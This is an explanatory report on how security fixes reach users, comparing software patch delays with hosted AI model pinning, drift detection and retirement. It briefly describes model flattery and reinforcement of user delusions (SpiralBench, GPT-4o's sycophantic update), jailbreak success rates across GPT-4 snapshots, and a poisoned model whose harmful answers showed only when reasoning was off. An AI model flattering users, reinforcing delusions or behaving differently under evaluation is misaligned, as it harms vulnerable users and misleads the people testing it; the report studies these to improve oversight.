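This covers only exploit writing. Attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, which is easier than attacking the whole browser. However, writing exploits used to require scarce experts, which limited how many people could attack during the patch's rollout. In the invented example, an attacker ready on day 59 would find 46% of systems exposed, while one ready on day 1 would find about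 99%.

Attackers already rely heavily on unpatched flaws. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, making it a more common starting point than stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Verizon collected the data before the most capable recent AI models appeared, so the figure doesn't include any effect those models have had since.

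### Why owners delay

Patches can be late even when organisations try to apply them on time, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the delays. In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) studied two such organisations, an Australian state health agency and the multinational company it had hired to patch the operating systems on the agency's 1,500 servers. Staff from both sides logged their patching tasks in shared spreadsheets and discussed them at fortnightly meetings. The researchers analysed more than four years of entries and observed 66 of the meetings.

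Of 232 completed tasks, 132 (57%) overran the agency's own deadlines, which allowed four weeks from a patch's release to its deployment. The share of all patches that were late may differ, because the spreadsheets had only 268 entries for 1,500 servers over four years and can't have listed every patch. They are more useful as a record of what went wrong.

The researchers sorted the causes of delay into nine groups, and most late tasks had several causes. Poor coordination was the largest group, with 25% of all recorded causes. Another 17% involved waiting for someone to supply information or other input. Most patches required a restart, so hospitals had to agree to a time when their systems could be down. Staff missed emails or did not know who was responsible for the next step. The teams had no shared online record of their servers and which patches each one had, so they had to ask each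 other and wait for an answer. Equifax's missing inventory was an extreme case of the same problem.

Such waits added up when the agency had to replace old versions of Internet Explorer on a group of servers. It allowed a week for the task, which took eleven months. More than two months in, one of the agency's teams still had to approve a quote from the contractor. Six weeks later, staff were still confirming the approval, and the contractor still had to provide a list of the affected servers.

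Testing caused only 15% of the delays, while 54% occurred during deployment, but when testing did overrun, it did so by an average of 3.6 months. A large organisation runs many combinations of programs and versions, and a patch that works with one may break another. Some of the agency's most important clinical systems depended on old software that no longer worked with current patches. The agency could replace those systems, retire them or pay the vendor for extended support. All of these options were expensive, and resolving the problem sometimes took months.

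Dumitraș (2015), a co-author of the Symantec study, describes a conflict in updating systems, which have to shorten the time in which attackers can exploit a flaw but also limit the risk of breaking other software that depends on the program. Faster installation leaves less time to limit that risk.

Owners also have reason to fear that an update will be faulty. The healthcare staff sometimes spent a long time investigating an error before realising that a patch had caused it. A much larger failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its own software. By Microsoft's estimate, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It also disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The update installed automatically, but someone had to repair many of the computers by hand.

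An owner who could have delayed that update by a day would have avoided the crash. Waiting is often sensible because other people will discover the faults first. But it works only if enough other owners do not wait, and it becomes riskier as attackers need less time to write exploits. A hospital that waits two weeks for reports of trouble takes a much greater risk if a working exploit may exist within hours.

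Some systems never get patches because the vendor has stopped issuing them. Arakas, Pallis and colleagues (2026), in *The Last of the Apaches*, used internet-wide scans to check 44.3 million servers that ran at least one of six popular programs, including the web servers Apache and Nginx and the scripting language PHP. More than 6 million ran at least one version that its developers no longer supported. The share varied from 61% of the servers running PHP to less than 0.1% of those running Squid, which stores copies of web pages so that they load faster. Four scans between October 2024 and January 2026 showed no steady decline in the use of unsupported versions, partly because developers kept ending support for more of them.

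An unsupported version doesn't always have a serious known flaw. Arakas and colleagues matched every unsupported copy of Apache to at least one high-severity vulnerability, but only 4.5% of the unsupported copies of PHP. They relied on version numbers, so they may have counted some servers whose owners had repaired the flaw themselves. The unsupported PHP servers are still a risk, because their owners will have no official patch to install if someone finds a serious flaw later. They would first have to upgrade to a supported version and test their software for compatibility.

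Finally, an owner who delays a patch often bears only part of the resulting harm. The people whose records Equifax lost had no say in how it ran its servers, and WannaCry could disrupt even hospitals that had patched. Verizon found that 48% of breaches now involve a third party, such as a supplier. An owner who weighs a certain outage tonight against its own share of a possible loss will tend to patch later than the people who depend on it would want. The healthcare study can't show how much delay this causes, because staff would be unlikely to record such a motive in a spreadsheet as the reason for a late task.

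### How much automatic updates help

Many of these delays disappear if the software updates itself, because nobody has to read an alert, find the affected computer or approve a restart. There is good evidence that this works for software in regular use. Nappa and colleagues cite an analysis of 300 million Windows Update users by Gkantsidis and colleagues. Before Microsoft switched on automatic updates by default, fewer than 5% of users had all the earlier patches. Afterwards 90% did, and 80% received a new patch within 24 hours.

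Dübendorfer and Frei found a similar effect in browsers using requests to Google's servers. Within 21 days of a new Chrome release, 97% of active copies were running it. Chrome updated silently, and users could not turn this off. The figure was 24% for Opera, which relied more on its users to install updates.

Chrome patches spread more slowly in the Symantec data, taking 246 days to reach 90% of the vulnerable computers and 447 days to reach 95%. The main difference is that Dübendorfer and Frei counted copies that people were using to browse, while Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that sat unused on a disk. The 97% figure is more relevant to whether people are browsing safely, but unused copies also pose a risk. Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker could sometimes get an old, forgotten copy of a program to run even though the user had an up-to-date one.

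Half of the computers in the study had Flash Player both in the browser and inside another Adobe product. Updating one copy left the other vulnerable, and a user who had updated one could reasonably think the problem was solved.

Across all ten programs, patches reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days when updates were silent and 41 days when they were manual. This modest difference probably understates the benefit of automatic updates. Firefox and Flash Player introduced silent updates only in 2012, near the end of the study, and older copies could not update themselves until their owners manually installed a newer version.

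Browsers now normally update automatically, and the delays that remain often occur before a patch reaches the user. Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart. But for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between a fix appearing in the public source code and reaching a release was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which should reduce exposure for every Firefox user without requiring anything more from them.

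Phone updates have had to pass through a longer chain of suppliers. A 2011 study that Nappa and colleagues cite found that flaws in the core of Android and in its device drivers took a median of 30 to 40 weeks to patch, because each phone's manufacturer had to deliver the update. The figure is too old to describe current phones, but the dependence on manufacturers still matters because an automatic updater can install only what the manufacturer sends it.

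Organisations often turn automatic updates off or stagger them. Windows Autopatch takes seven days partly for safety, since a gradual rollout lets administrators stop a faulty update before it reaches every computer. After the CrowdStrike failure, few administrators would want to lose that ability. Other equipment cannot restart whenever a patch arrives. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for updates.

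Automatic updates greatly increase β for connected devices in everyday use. They reduce f less, because many systems that never get a patch have no working updater or run unsupported software.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act addresses both problems by placing duties on manufacturers. As Arakas and colleagues summarise it, manufacturers must generally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is longer. Where it suits the product, they must also switch on automatic security updates by default and give users an easy way to opt out. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

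The Act should make unsupported products rarer over time, but most of its duties cover only products that manufacturers place on the market after the 2027 date. It will do less about owners who stay on an old version when a supported one exists. Supported versions of PHP are already free, yet most of the PHP servers that Arakas and colleagues found were not running one.

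## Version pinning: which fixes reach a developer who has frozen the model

An alias is a hosted model's closest equivalent to automatic updates, and a developer who pins a snapshot gives that up. But pinning freezes only part of the system that answers a request, so some fixes still reach a pinned application.

### One request under two names

Suppose two companies run similar advice apps for parents. One app requests a model by its alias, and the other requests the snapshot that the alias currently points to. A parent asks each app about the dose of a children's painkiller, and both give the same wrong answer.

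Each request passes through several components. A router sends it to the weights that match the model name. Safety classifiers, which are separate models, may screen the question on the way in and the answer on the way out. In between, the main model scores the possible next words and sampling software picks one.

On Tuesday the provider sets a classifier to catch answers about doses. Both apps get this fix with their next request. On Friday the provider finishes a corrected snapshot and redirects the alias to it. The first app now gives the right dose. The second app still runs on the old weights, and only the classifier stops the wrong dose from reaching parents. If the provider removes the classifier because the new model no longer needs it, the fault returns in the second app. So the provider has to keep the classifier for as long as it serves the old snapshot.

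A system-layer fix also has to be applied to the API to reach developers who use it. Rewording a chatbot's system prompt helps only chatbot users, because API developers can write their own prompts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had announced it might route sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to a newer model, but reports no sign of this routing in the API. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Different filters, prompts or training could each explain the gap.

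Aliases do not always point to the newest model either. They can lag behind a release. In November 2023, OpenAI said gpt-3.5-turbo would move to a newer snapshot on 11 December, according to a developer forum post, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023). As of September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave the company's usual delay as up to a week. An alias can also stop moving. When OpenAI shut down gpt-4 in October 2026, it listed the alias beside gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 snapshot that it shut down at the same time. An application that requested gpt-4 to stay up to date was apparently still getting a model more than three years old.

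### What providers promise to keep fixed

Anthropic makes the most precise promise. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it commits never to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The router, safety classifiers and sampling software can still change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. A developer who pins a model ID therefore gets fixes to those components but not to the model itself.

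Every API customer of Anthropic's newer models now uses a pinned version. Older Claude models had dated IDs, and some also had short aliases. Since the 4.6 generation, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 has itself been the ID of one fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that such names point to the latest version. A developer who chooses the short name hoping for automatic corrections has pinned the model instead.

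OpenAI's position is less clear. A copy of its compatibility policy on Apidog, a site for API developers, recommends pinned versions as the best way to get consistent behaviour but doesn't explicitly guarantee that the weights will stay the same. The policy also classes changes in behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible, so OpenAI doesn't treat them as breaking changes even if a customer's prompts stop working.

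OpenAI sometimes repairs a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and, three days later, a fix for a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. Customers did not have to switch to a new model name to get the fix. OpenAI advised those who used images to rerun their evaluations.

It treats the alias chat-latest differently, warning that the model behind it will change regularly and recommending other models for production use. The changelog records updates to the alias on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, but the entries do not describe how the model's behaviour changed.

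Abraham and Bucknall report that Google tells customers its auto-updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable model. All nine providers in their survey offer versioned names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin. Only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

### Why developers pin

A developer often spends weeks finding a prompt that works, and the prompt may work less well on another snapshot. Other software may also depend on the exact format of the model's answers. For example, a program built to receive only code can fail if the model adds a sentence before the code.

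OpenAI said in 2023 that it let customers pin a model version because a new model could do worse on some tasks even if it improved on most measures. The forum post *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes this explanation.

Researchers pin models so that others can repeat their experiments. In *Feature Request*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a dated version of GPT-5's chat model because its behaviour could otherwise change after researchers publish their results. A second user found through trial and error that this model suited their application best, but could not pin it.

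Audits depend on stability for a similar reason. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that a regulator who checks a model once assumes the provider will keep serving it. If the provider changes the model, the approval covers a version that customers no longer use.

### What changes from one snapshot to the next

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the study shows what a developer could face when moving between pinned versions. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

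| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified numbers as prime or not | 84% | 51% |
| Wrote code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 87% | 82% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| Directly answered the same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

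The first version of the study drew attention because it seemed to show that GPT-4 was getting worse. It tested the model only on prime numbers, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added a test on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "not prime", so the apparent decline was mostly a change in the model's default guess.

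Chen and colleagues then added non-primes to their own test, which produced the figures in the table. The March score of 84% still doesn't show that GPT-4 could test for primes. The critics had left out numbers with small factors, but Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that rejected only those numbers and called the rest prime would score about 84% without doing any division.

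The critics also pointed out that the June snapshot wrote better code but wrapped it in formatting marks, which the first version of the study counted as failure. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a given prompt) and found no evidence that GPT-4's capability had declined.

That answers the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but it doesn't help a developer whose product has stopped working. The critics themselves warned that changes in behaviour could break applications even when the model kept the underlying capability. Averages can also hide such changes. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12% of its answers changed, because the June snapshot corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

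The same two snapshots also show a drawback of pinning. A developer who stayed on the March version kept getting code that ran as delivered, but that version also answered 78% of the sensitive questions when someone used a popular jailbreak.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Kirgis and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the name stays the same and the model changes. In October 2025, they tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest using 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, a benchmark in which another model plays a user drifting into delusion. They compared the results with SpiralBench's own August tests.

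In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreement and referral to help. By October the ratio had reversed. Two teams ran the tests, so a difference in method could have contributed, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times. The reversal is based on grades from another AI model. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, also found more helpful behaviour than harmful, but only by about 2.6 to 1.

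Developers whose applications used the alias got this improvement without doing any work. But anyone who relied on the August results in October would have been badly wrong about the model. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing loses most of its value if the model can change the next day.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect changes like this. They send a model the single letter "x" and request one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model considered each possible token. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and calculate

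S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens that appear in the results, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after a given time. A value of S far above its usual level suggests that something has changed. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per model.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular company) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, though about six would be expected at the average rate across all the companies. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable. Two hosting companies told the researchers that they could not share details about the suspected changes.

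The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It would probably miss a new safety classifier too, because a classifier would not block the letter "x". It also needs log probabilities, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

Developers who test a new snapshot themselves need to know how much their results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two sets of answers from the same model, since any difference between them must be noise. Chen and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-3.5. Repeated runs of one snapshot disagreed on 3% to 7% of opinion questions, while 27% of answers changed between March and June, far more than chance would explain.

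Kaplan also found that test settings can hide a change. A small model trained on harmful medical advice gave normal-looking answers when it reasoned step by step, even with three-quarters of its training examples harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer who tests a new snapshot in one setting and runs it in another could miss a serious problem.

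### What the 2026 scorecard found

Abraham and Bucknall's survey, published in August 2026, scored the nine providers on 29 questions about versions, release notes, retirement and safety evaluations. The average score was 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8.

Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, so a lack of safety testing was not the main reason for low scores. But none provides a verifiable link between those results and the model in service. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while API customers request names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI does not state which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot it evaluated.

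The seven hosting companies answered four further questions, and six met three of the four criteria. Only Together AI disclosed its models' quantization, the reduced numerical precision that hosts often use to run a model more cheaply. Two hosts can offer the same weights under the same name and still return somewhat different answers if they quantize the model differently.

Outsiders also face legal limits on testing. Six of the nine providers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be used to prevent it. Cohere, which earned the second-most points for transparency, explicitly bans benchmarking.

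One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. The scores measure what providers disclose publicly, so a low score does not prove that a provider changes its models carelessly.

### Stability against correction

A provider that changes a model for everyone can correct a dangerous fault within hours. If developers had to upgrade themselves, many would never learn of the fault, or would put off upgrading because their product seems to work. Their users bear much of the harm and usually don't know which snapshot an app runs on. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, was vulnerable to a jailbreak that anyone could look up.

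Providers may have reason to keep quiet about some fixes. Like a software patch, a detailed announcement about a corrected model could show attackers what to try on the old snapshot while it remains available.

Supporters of pinning can reply that an update replaces a known fault with unknown ones. A company that has used a snapshot for a year may have learned its weaknesses and built safeguards around them, and those safeguards could fail on a new version. The company can't test every prompt, and a new snapshot that is safer on average may be worse at the task the company needs it for.

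A channel that delivers fixes to every user can also deliver mistakes. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so flattering that many users complained, and OpenAI reversed it after a week. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in the same year in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees. Pinning would have protected an application from a change like OpenAI's, but not from an altered system prompt that the provider applied to every version.

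Much of this conflict comes from secrecy, which providers could reduce without giving up quick fixes. OpenAI's image fix in September reached customers under the same model names, and OpenAI told them in its announcement what to retest. Abraham and Bucknall propose making such notices compulsory. Under their scheme, a provider would log changes to components such as filters and system prompts, update its documentation when behaviour shifted beyond a set threshold, and repeat its safety evaluation after a large change in capability or refusals.

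Even after disclosing a fault in a pinned model's weights, the provider has to decide whether to filter the bad answers, change the weights despite promising to keep them fixed, or withdraw the snapshot. A filter is reasonable when the bad answers are easy to recognise, as with painkiller doses. It is much less useful when a model tends to encourage delusions over twenty turns of conversation, because each answer may look harmless by itself. For faults like that, the developer has to move to a new snapshot. The case for letting the developer alone decide when to move is weakest when the harm falls on other people.

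### The missing number

How much this matters depends on how many requests go to pinned models. The survival curve for patches can include this share, p:

S(t) = p × [f + (1 − f)e^(−βt)]

Here t is the number of days since the provider redirected the alias to the corrected snapshot. Requests through the alias get the fix at once, so only the pinned share, p, still lacks it. Of that share, a fraction f never moves and the rest move at a daily rate β. If 40% of requests were pinned, 40% would still lack the fix on the first day. For Anthropic's newer models, p is 100% because every model ID is a fixed snapshot.

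No public figure for p exists across the main providers, and none of Abraham and Bucknall's 29 questions covers it. The providers could calculate it easily, since every API request includes a model name. Without that figure, nobody outside these companies can estimate how many people a model-layer fix reaches on the day it is released.

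## Delayed retirement: how long superseded models stay in use

An application pinned to a model snapshot misses later corrections to the weights only while the provider keeps serving that snapshot. Once the provider retires it, the application must switch to another model or stop working. Installed software has no such limit, and a computer can keep running Windows XP for years after Microsoft ended support. For hosted models, the limit depends on when the provider announces a retirement and how much notice it gives.

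### From replacement to failed requests

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went through the usual sequence. Its snapshot is dated 5 August 2025, and that of a successor, Claude Opus 4.5, is dated 1 November 2025. Customers could then switch but did not have to. On 5 June 2026, Anthropic deprecated Opus 4.1, set a retirement date and recommended a replacement. The model kept working for another 61 days. From 5 August 2026, any application that still requested it received a 404 ("not found") error.

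According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI has cited declining use and a wish to make it easier for developers to choose a model. None of these reasons concerns faults, so by default a seriously flawed snapshot stays in service as long as a sound one.

Microsoft's *Model retirements* allows emergency retirements over security or compliance problems, much like OpenAI's exception for safety. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave only three days' notice that it would retire four code-writing models. One of them appears in a later list with a shutdown date of January 2024, so OpenAI must have kept it or brought it back.

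### How much notice customers get

OpenAI does not always give the six months' notice it promises for generally available models. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and their mini versions, on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is three months' notice instead of six and that OpenAI gave no reason. Later that month, a user of OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown lacked the required notice.

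Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months, and Anthropic gave about that much notice for the models it deprecated in the first half of 2025. Since August 2025, its notice periods have ranged from 60 to 114 days. For each new model, Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

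Google takes a third approach. It publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for each generally available Gemini model and sets the exact date later (Kim 2026, *When the Model Retires*). For preview models, it gives at least two weeks' notice. Google can also change the exact date after setting it, as it did when it postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March 2026 to 1 June.

A retirement notice helps only if it reaches someone who can change the application. OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers using a deprecated model, but Anthropic warns customers who use Claude through a cloud platform not to rely on an email. Kim found that some developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, and notes that an email may go to a contractor who set up the account but has since left.

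Some users depend on a model they didn't choose. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make, warned customers that workflows using either of two Claude models would fail. Digital Matters warns that a website's owner may be using GPT-4o mini through a plugin installed in 2024, and that a search of the code would miss the model's name because it is stored in a database. Equifax had the same trouble finding Struts. OpenAI now lets programs look up a model's shutdown date through its API, which could help plugin makers warn their users.

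Cloud companies that resell models can set their own retirement dates, but this does not always give customers longer. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, standard Azure deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots would retire on 31 March 2026, and other types of deployment on 1 October. OpenAI's API served one of the snapshots until 23 October and will serve the other until January 2027. The cloud company DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days' notice but may adjust this to match the model developer's schedule.

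Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, which may be earlier or later than Anthropic's. If Anthropic withdrew a faulty model from its own platforms, customers of these services could keep using it until the services withdrew it too.

### The forty months of gpt-4-0613

OpenAI announced the snapshot gpt-4-0613 on 13 June 2023. On 22 April 2026, it gave 184 days' notice that it would shut the snapshot down on 23 October. Four days after the shutdown date, Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched the model off. *OpenAI API models*, a list on the product-support tracker endoflife.date, gives the same shutdown date. The snapshot was available for 1,228 days, or about 40 months.

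The model gpt-4-0613 was out of date for most of its time in service. OpenAI released better models in November 2023 (GPT-4 Turbo) and May 2024 (GPT-4o), but kept gpt-4-0613 in service for 29 months after the GPT-4o release.

The table compares it with five other snapshots, using the dates in their names as the start of their lifetimes.

| Snapshot | Notice | Retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
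| gpt-4-0314 | 181 days | 26 March 2026 | 36 months |
| gpt-4-0613 | 184 days | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 183 days | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | 60 days | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 61 days | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 61 days | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

Newer models have had much shorter lifetimes. Kim cites trackers that put the typical lifetime at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and the other two 2025 models in the table lasted somewhat longer, but all three lasted less than half as long as gpt-4-0613.

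The first row is the most troubling for safety because it is the March 2023 snapshot, which Chen and colleagues found much easier to jailbreak than the June snapshot, gpt-4-0613. The June snapshot was in effect a partial fix. OpenAI closed the March snapshot to new users in January 2024 and had said it might retire the model as early as June 2024. Existing users could keep it until March 2026, more than 33 months after the safer version came out. Filters around the model may have stopped some harmful answers in the meantime.

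### What developers do with the notice

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to see how developers respond when a model is retired. Searches for the names of retired models, combined with words such as "migrate" and "deprecated", returned 22,555 commits (recorded changes to code) in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For 3,933 of them, the shutdown had already happened by the time of the study, so Kim could tell whether the developer made the change before or after it.

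Two people checked a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be actual migrations. Many of the others updated a list of models or moved an application to the model in question instead of away from it. These false matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown. After correcting for them, Kim estimated that developers made 82% of migrations after the model had shut down, up from 72% in the uncorrected data. Only 27% of these late migrations came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months.

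The 82% figure counts late migrations of every kind, not only repairs to broken applications. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, the checkers classed 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakage, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. These figures suggest that about a third of all migrations were late repairs. Some of the other late changes probably came from projects that nobody was using, or from developers who had already stopped using the model and deleted its name afterwards.

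Some applications broke without anyone noticing. In 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had hidden the error, for example by showing an apology or sample data, so users had no way to tell that the model behind it was gone. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Developers made an estimated 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models after the models had shut down, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. The figure was 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of tools for building chat assistants, which shut down in August 2026 after a year's notice. Kim calculated that a notice period about 2.7 times as long reduced the odds of a late migration by roughly three-quarters.

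That estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API, which was not a model. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, and Kim acknowledges that this may have encouraged them to plan ahead. OpenAI's five other retirements with enough data had about six to eight months' notice and uncorrected late shares of 59% to 97%. Anthropic's six had two to four months' notice and uncorrected late shares of 79% to 98%. Six months' notice may therefore be only modestly better than two, and a year's notice might not work as well for an ordinary model as it did for the Assistants API.

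A firm shutdown date also seems to matter. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made about 25 times as many changes as in a typical week beforehand. They switched from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose shutdown date moved, at a nearly constant rate from February to July 2026, with no rush before or after the shutdown. Kim could not tell whether Google had withdrawn the model gradually or whether the projects in the sample depended on it less.

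The amount of work depended on the type of application, as Kim's medians show.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added | Made after shutdown (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

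Most late developers therefore had very little code to change. Many only had to replace one name with another, although newer models sometimes reject settings that older ones accepted. Kim could not see how much testing developers did. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Developers may have tested without recording it, but many seem to have given users a new model without systematically checking how its answers differed.

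Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Experience did not help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of changes were late in the first retirement and the same share were late in subsequent ones, though developers were quicker to make repairs in those later retirements. Projects that already sent their requests through software that makes it easier to switch models had less code to change than most projects of similar complexity, but were about as likely to be late.

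All of this evidence comes from public code, and companies with paying customers may watch their suppliers more closely. The searches also found only developers who named the old model when describing the change. They missed developers who switched early but described the change more vaguely, as well as projects that broke and were never repaired. Missing the early switchers makes developers look later than they are, while missing the broken projects makes them look more punctual, so the true share could be above or below 82%.

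### Outages against exposure

Unpatched software usually keeps working with its flaw in place, whereas a program that still depends on a retired model fails and so stops exposing anyone to the model's flaw. Retirement therefore reduces f, the share of systems that never get the fix, almost to zero, which no software vendor in the earlier studies achieved. It also causes an outage for everyone who was not ready.

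Longer notice reduces the outages but leaves the fault in service. Suppose that 100 applications use a faulty snapshot, and that the provider releases a corrected one and announces the retirement of the old one on the same day. Kim's figures give two rough cases. With 60 days' notice, 89 applications are still using the old snapshot on the last day. With a year's notice, 13 are. If the others leave at an even pace, residual exposure is the average number still using the snapshot multiplied by the number of days:

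60 days' notice: (100 + 89) / 2 × 60 ≈ 5,700 application-days

365 days' notice: (100 + 13) / 2 × 365 ≈ 20,600 application-days

The longer notice puts far fewer applications at risk of an outage but more than triples the exposure. That trade-off is worthwhile for a routine retirement, where the old model is merely worse than the new one, but not for a dangerous fault, unless a filter can catch the bad answers in the meantime.

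The length of a retirement notice may matter less than the delay before it is issued. Halving the six-month notice for gpt-4-0613 would have shortened the model's time in service by three months. Giving the same notice on the day GPT-4o came out would have shortened it by almost two years. A provider using retirement as a safety measure would therefore have to start the process when it discovers a fault, instead of waiting for use to decline.

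Customers also have a good reason to wait, because the recommended replacement can change after notice is given. OpenAI gave notice for GPT-5 on 11 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and became the recommended replacement, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, released at the end of September. A company that waited had to test only one new model, while one that moved in June could have had to test a second a few months later.

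A shutdown is also not always final. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point. Neither policy is a problem for a model that is simply old, but if a model were withdrawn because of a fault, the provider would have to decide whether its largest customers could keep it.

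### GPT-4o: a quick rollback and a slow retirement

OpenAI handled two kinds of GPT-4o withdrawal differently. It began to reverse the overly flattering update of April 2025 within days. It still had the previous version and controlled which version ChatGPT used, so nobody else had to do anything.

A rollback like this can fix a fault only if an update introduced it. Many people thought GPT-4o was too agreeable even without the April changes, and OpenAI had no better earlier version to restore. Addressing that complaint meant moving people to a different model, which took much longer.

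OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers after strong protests. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

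On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Business customers could use it in Custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April. Existing conversations kept working because ChatGPT moved them to a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A chatbot provider can switch users to a new model more easily than an API provider can, because no customer's code depends on the format of the answers.

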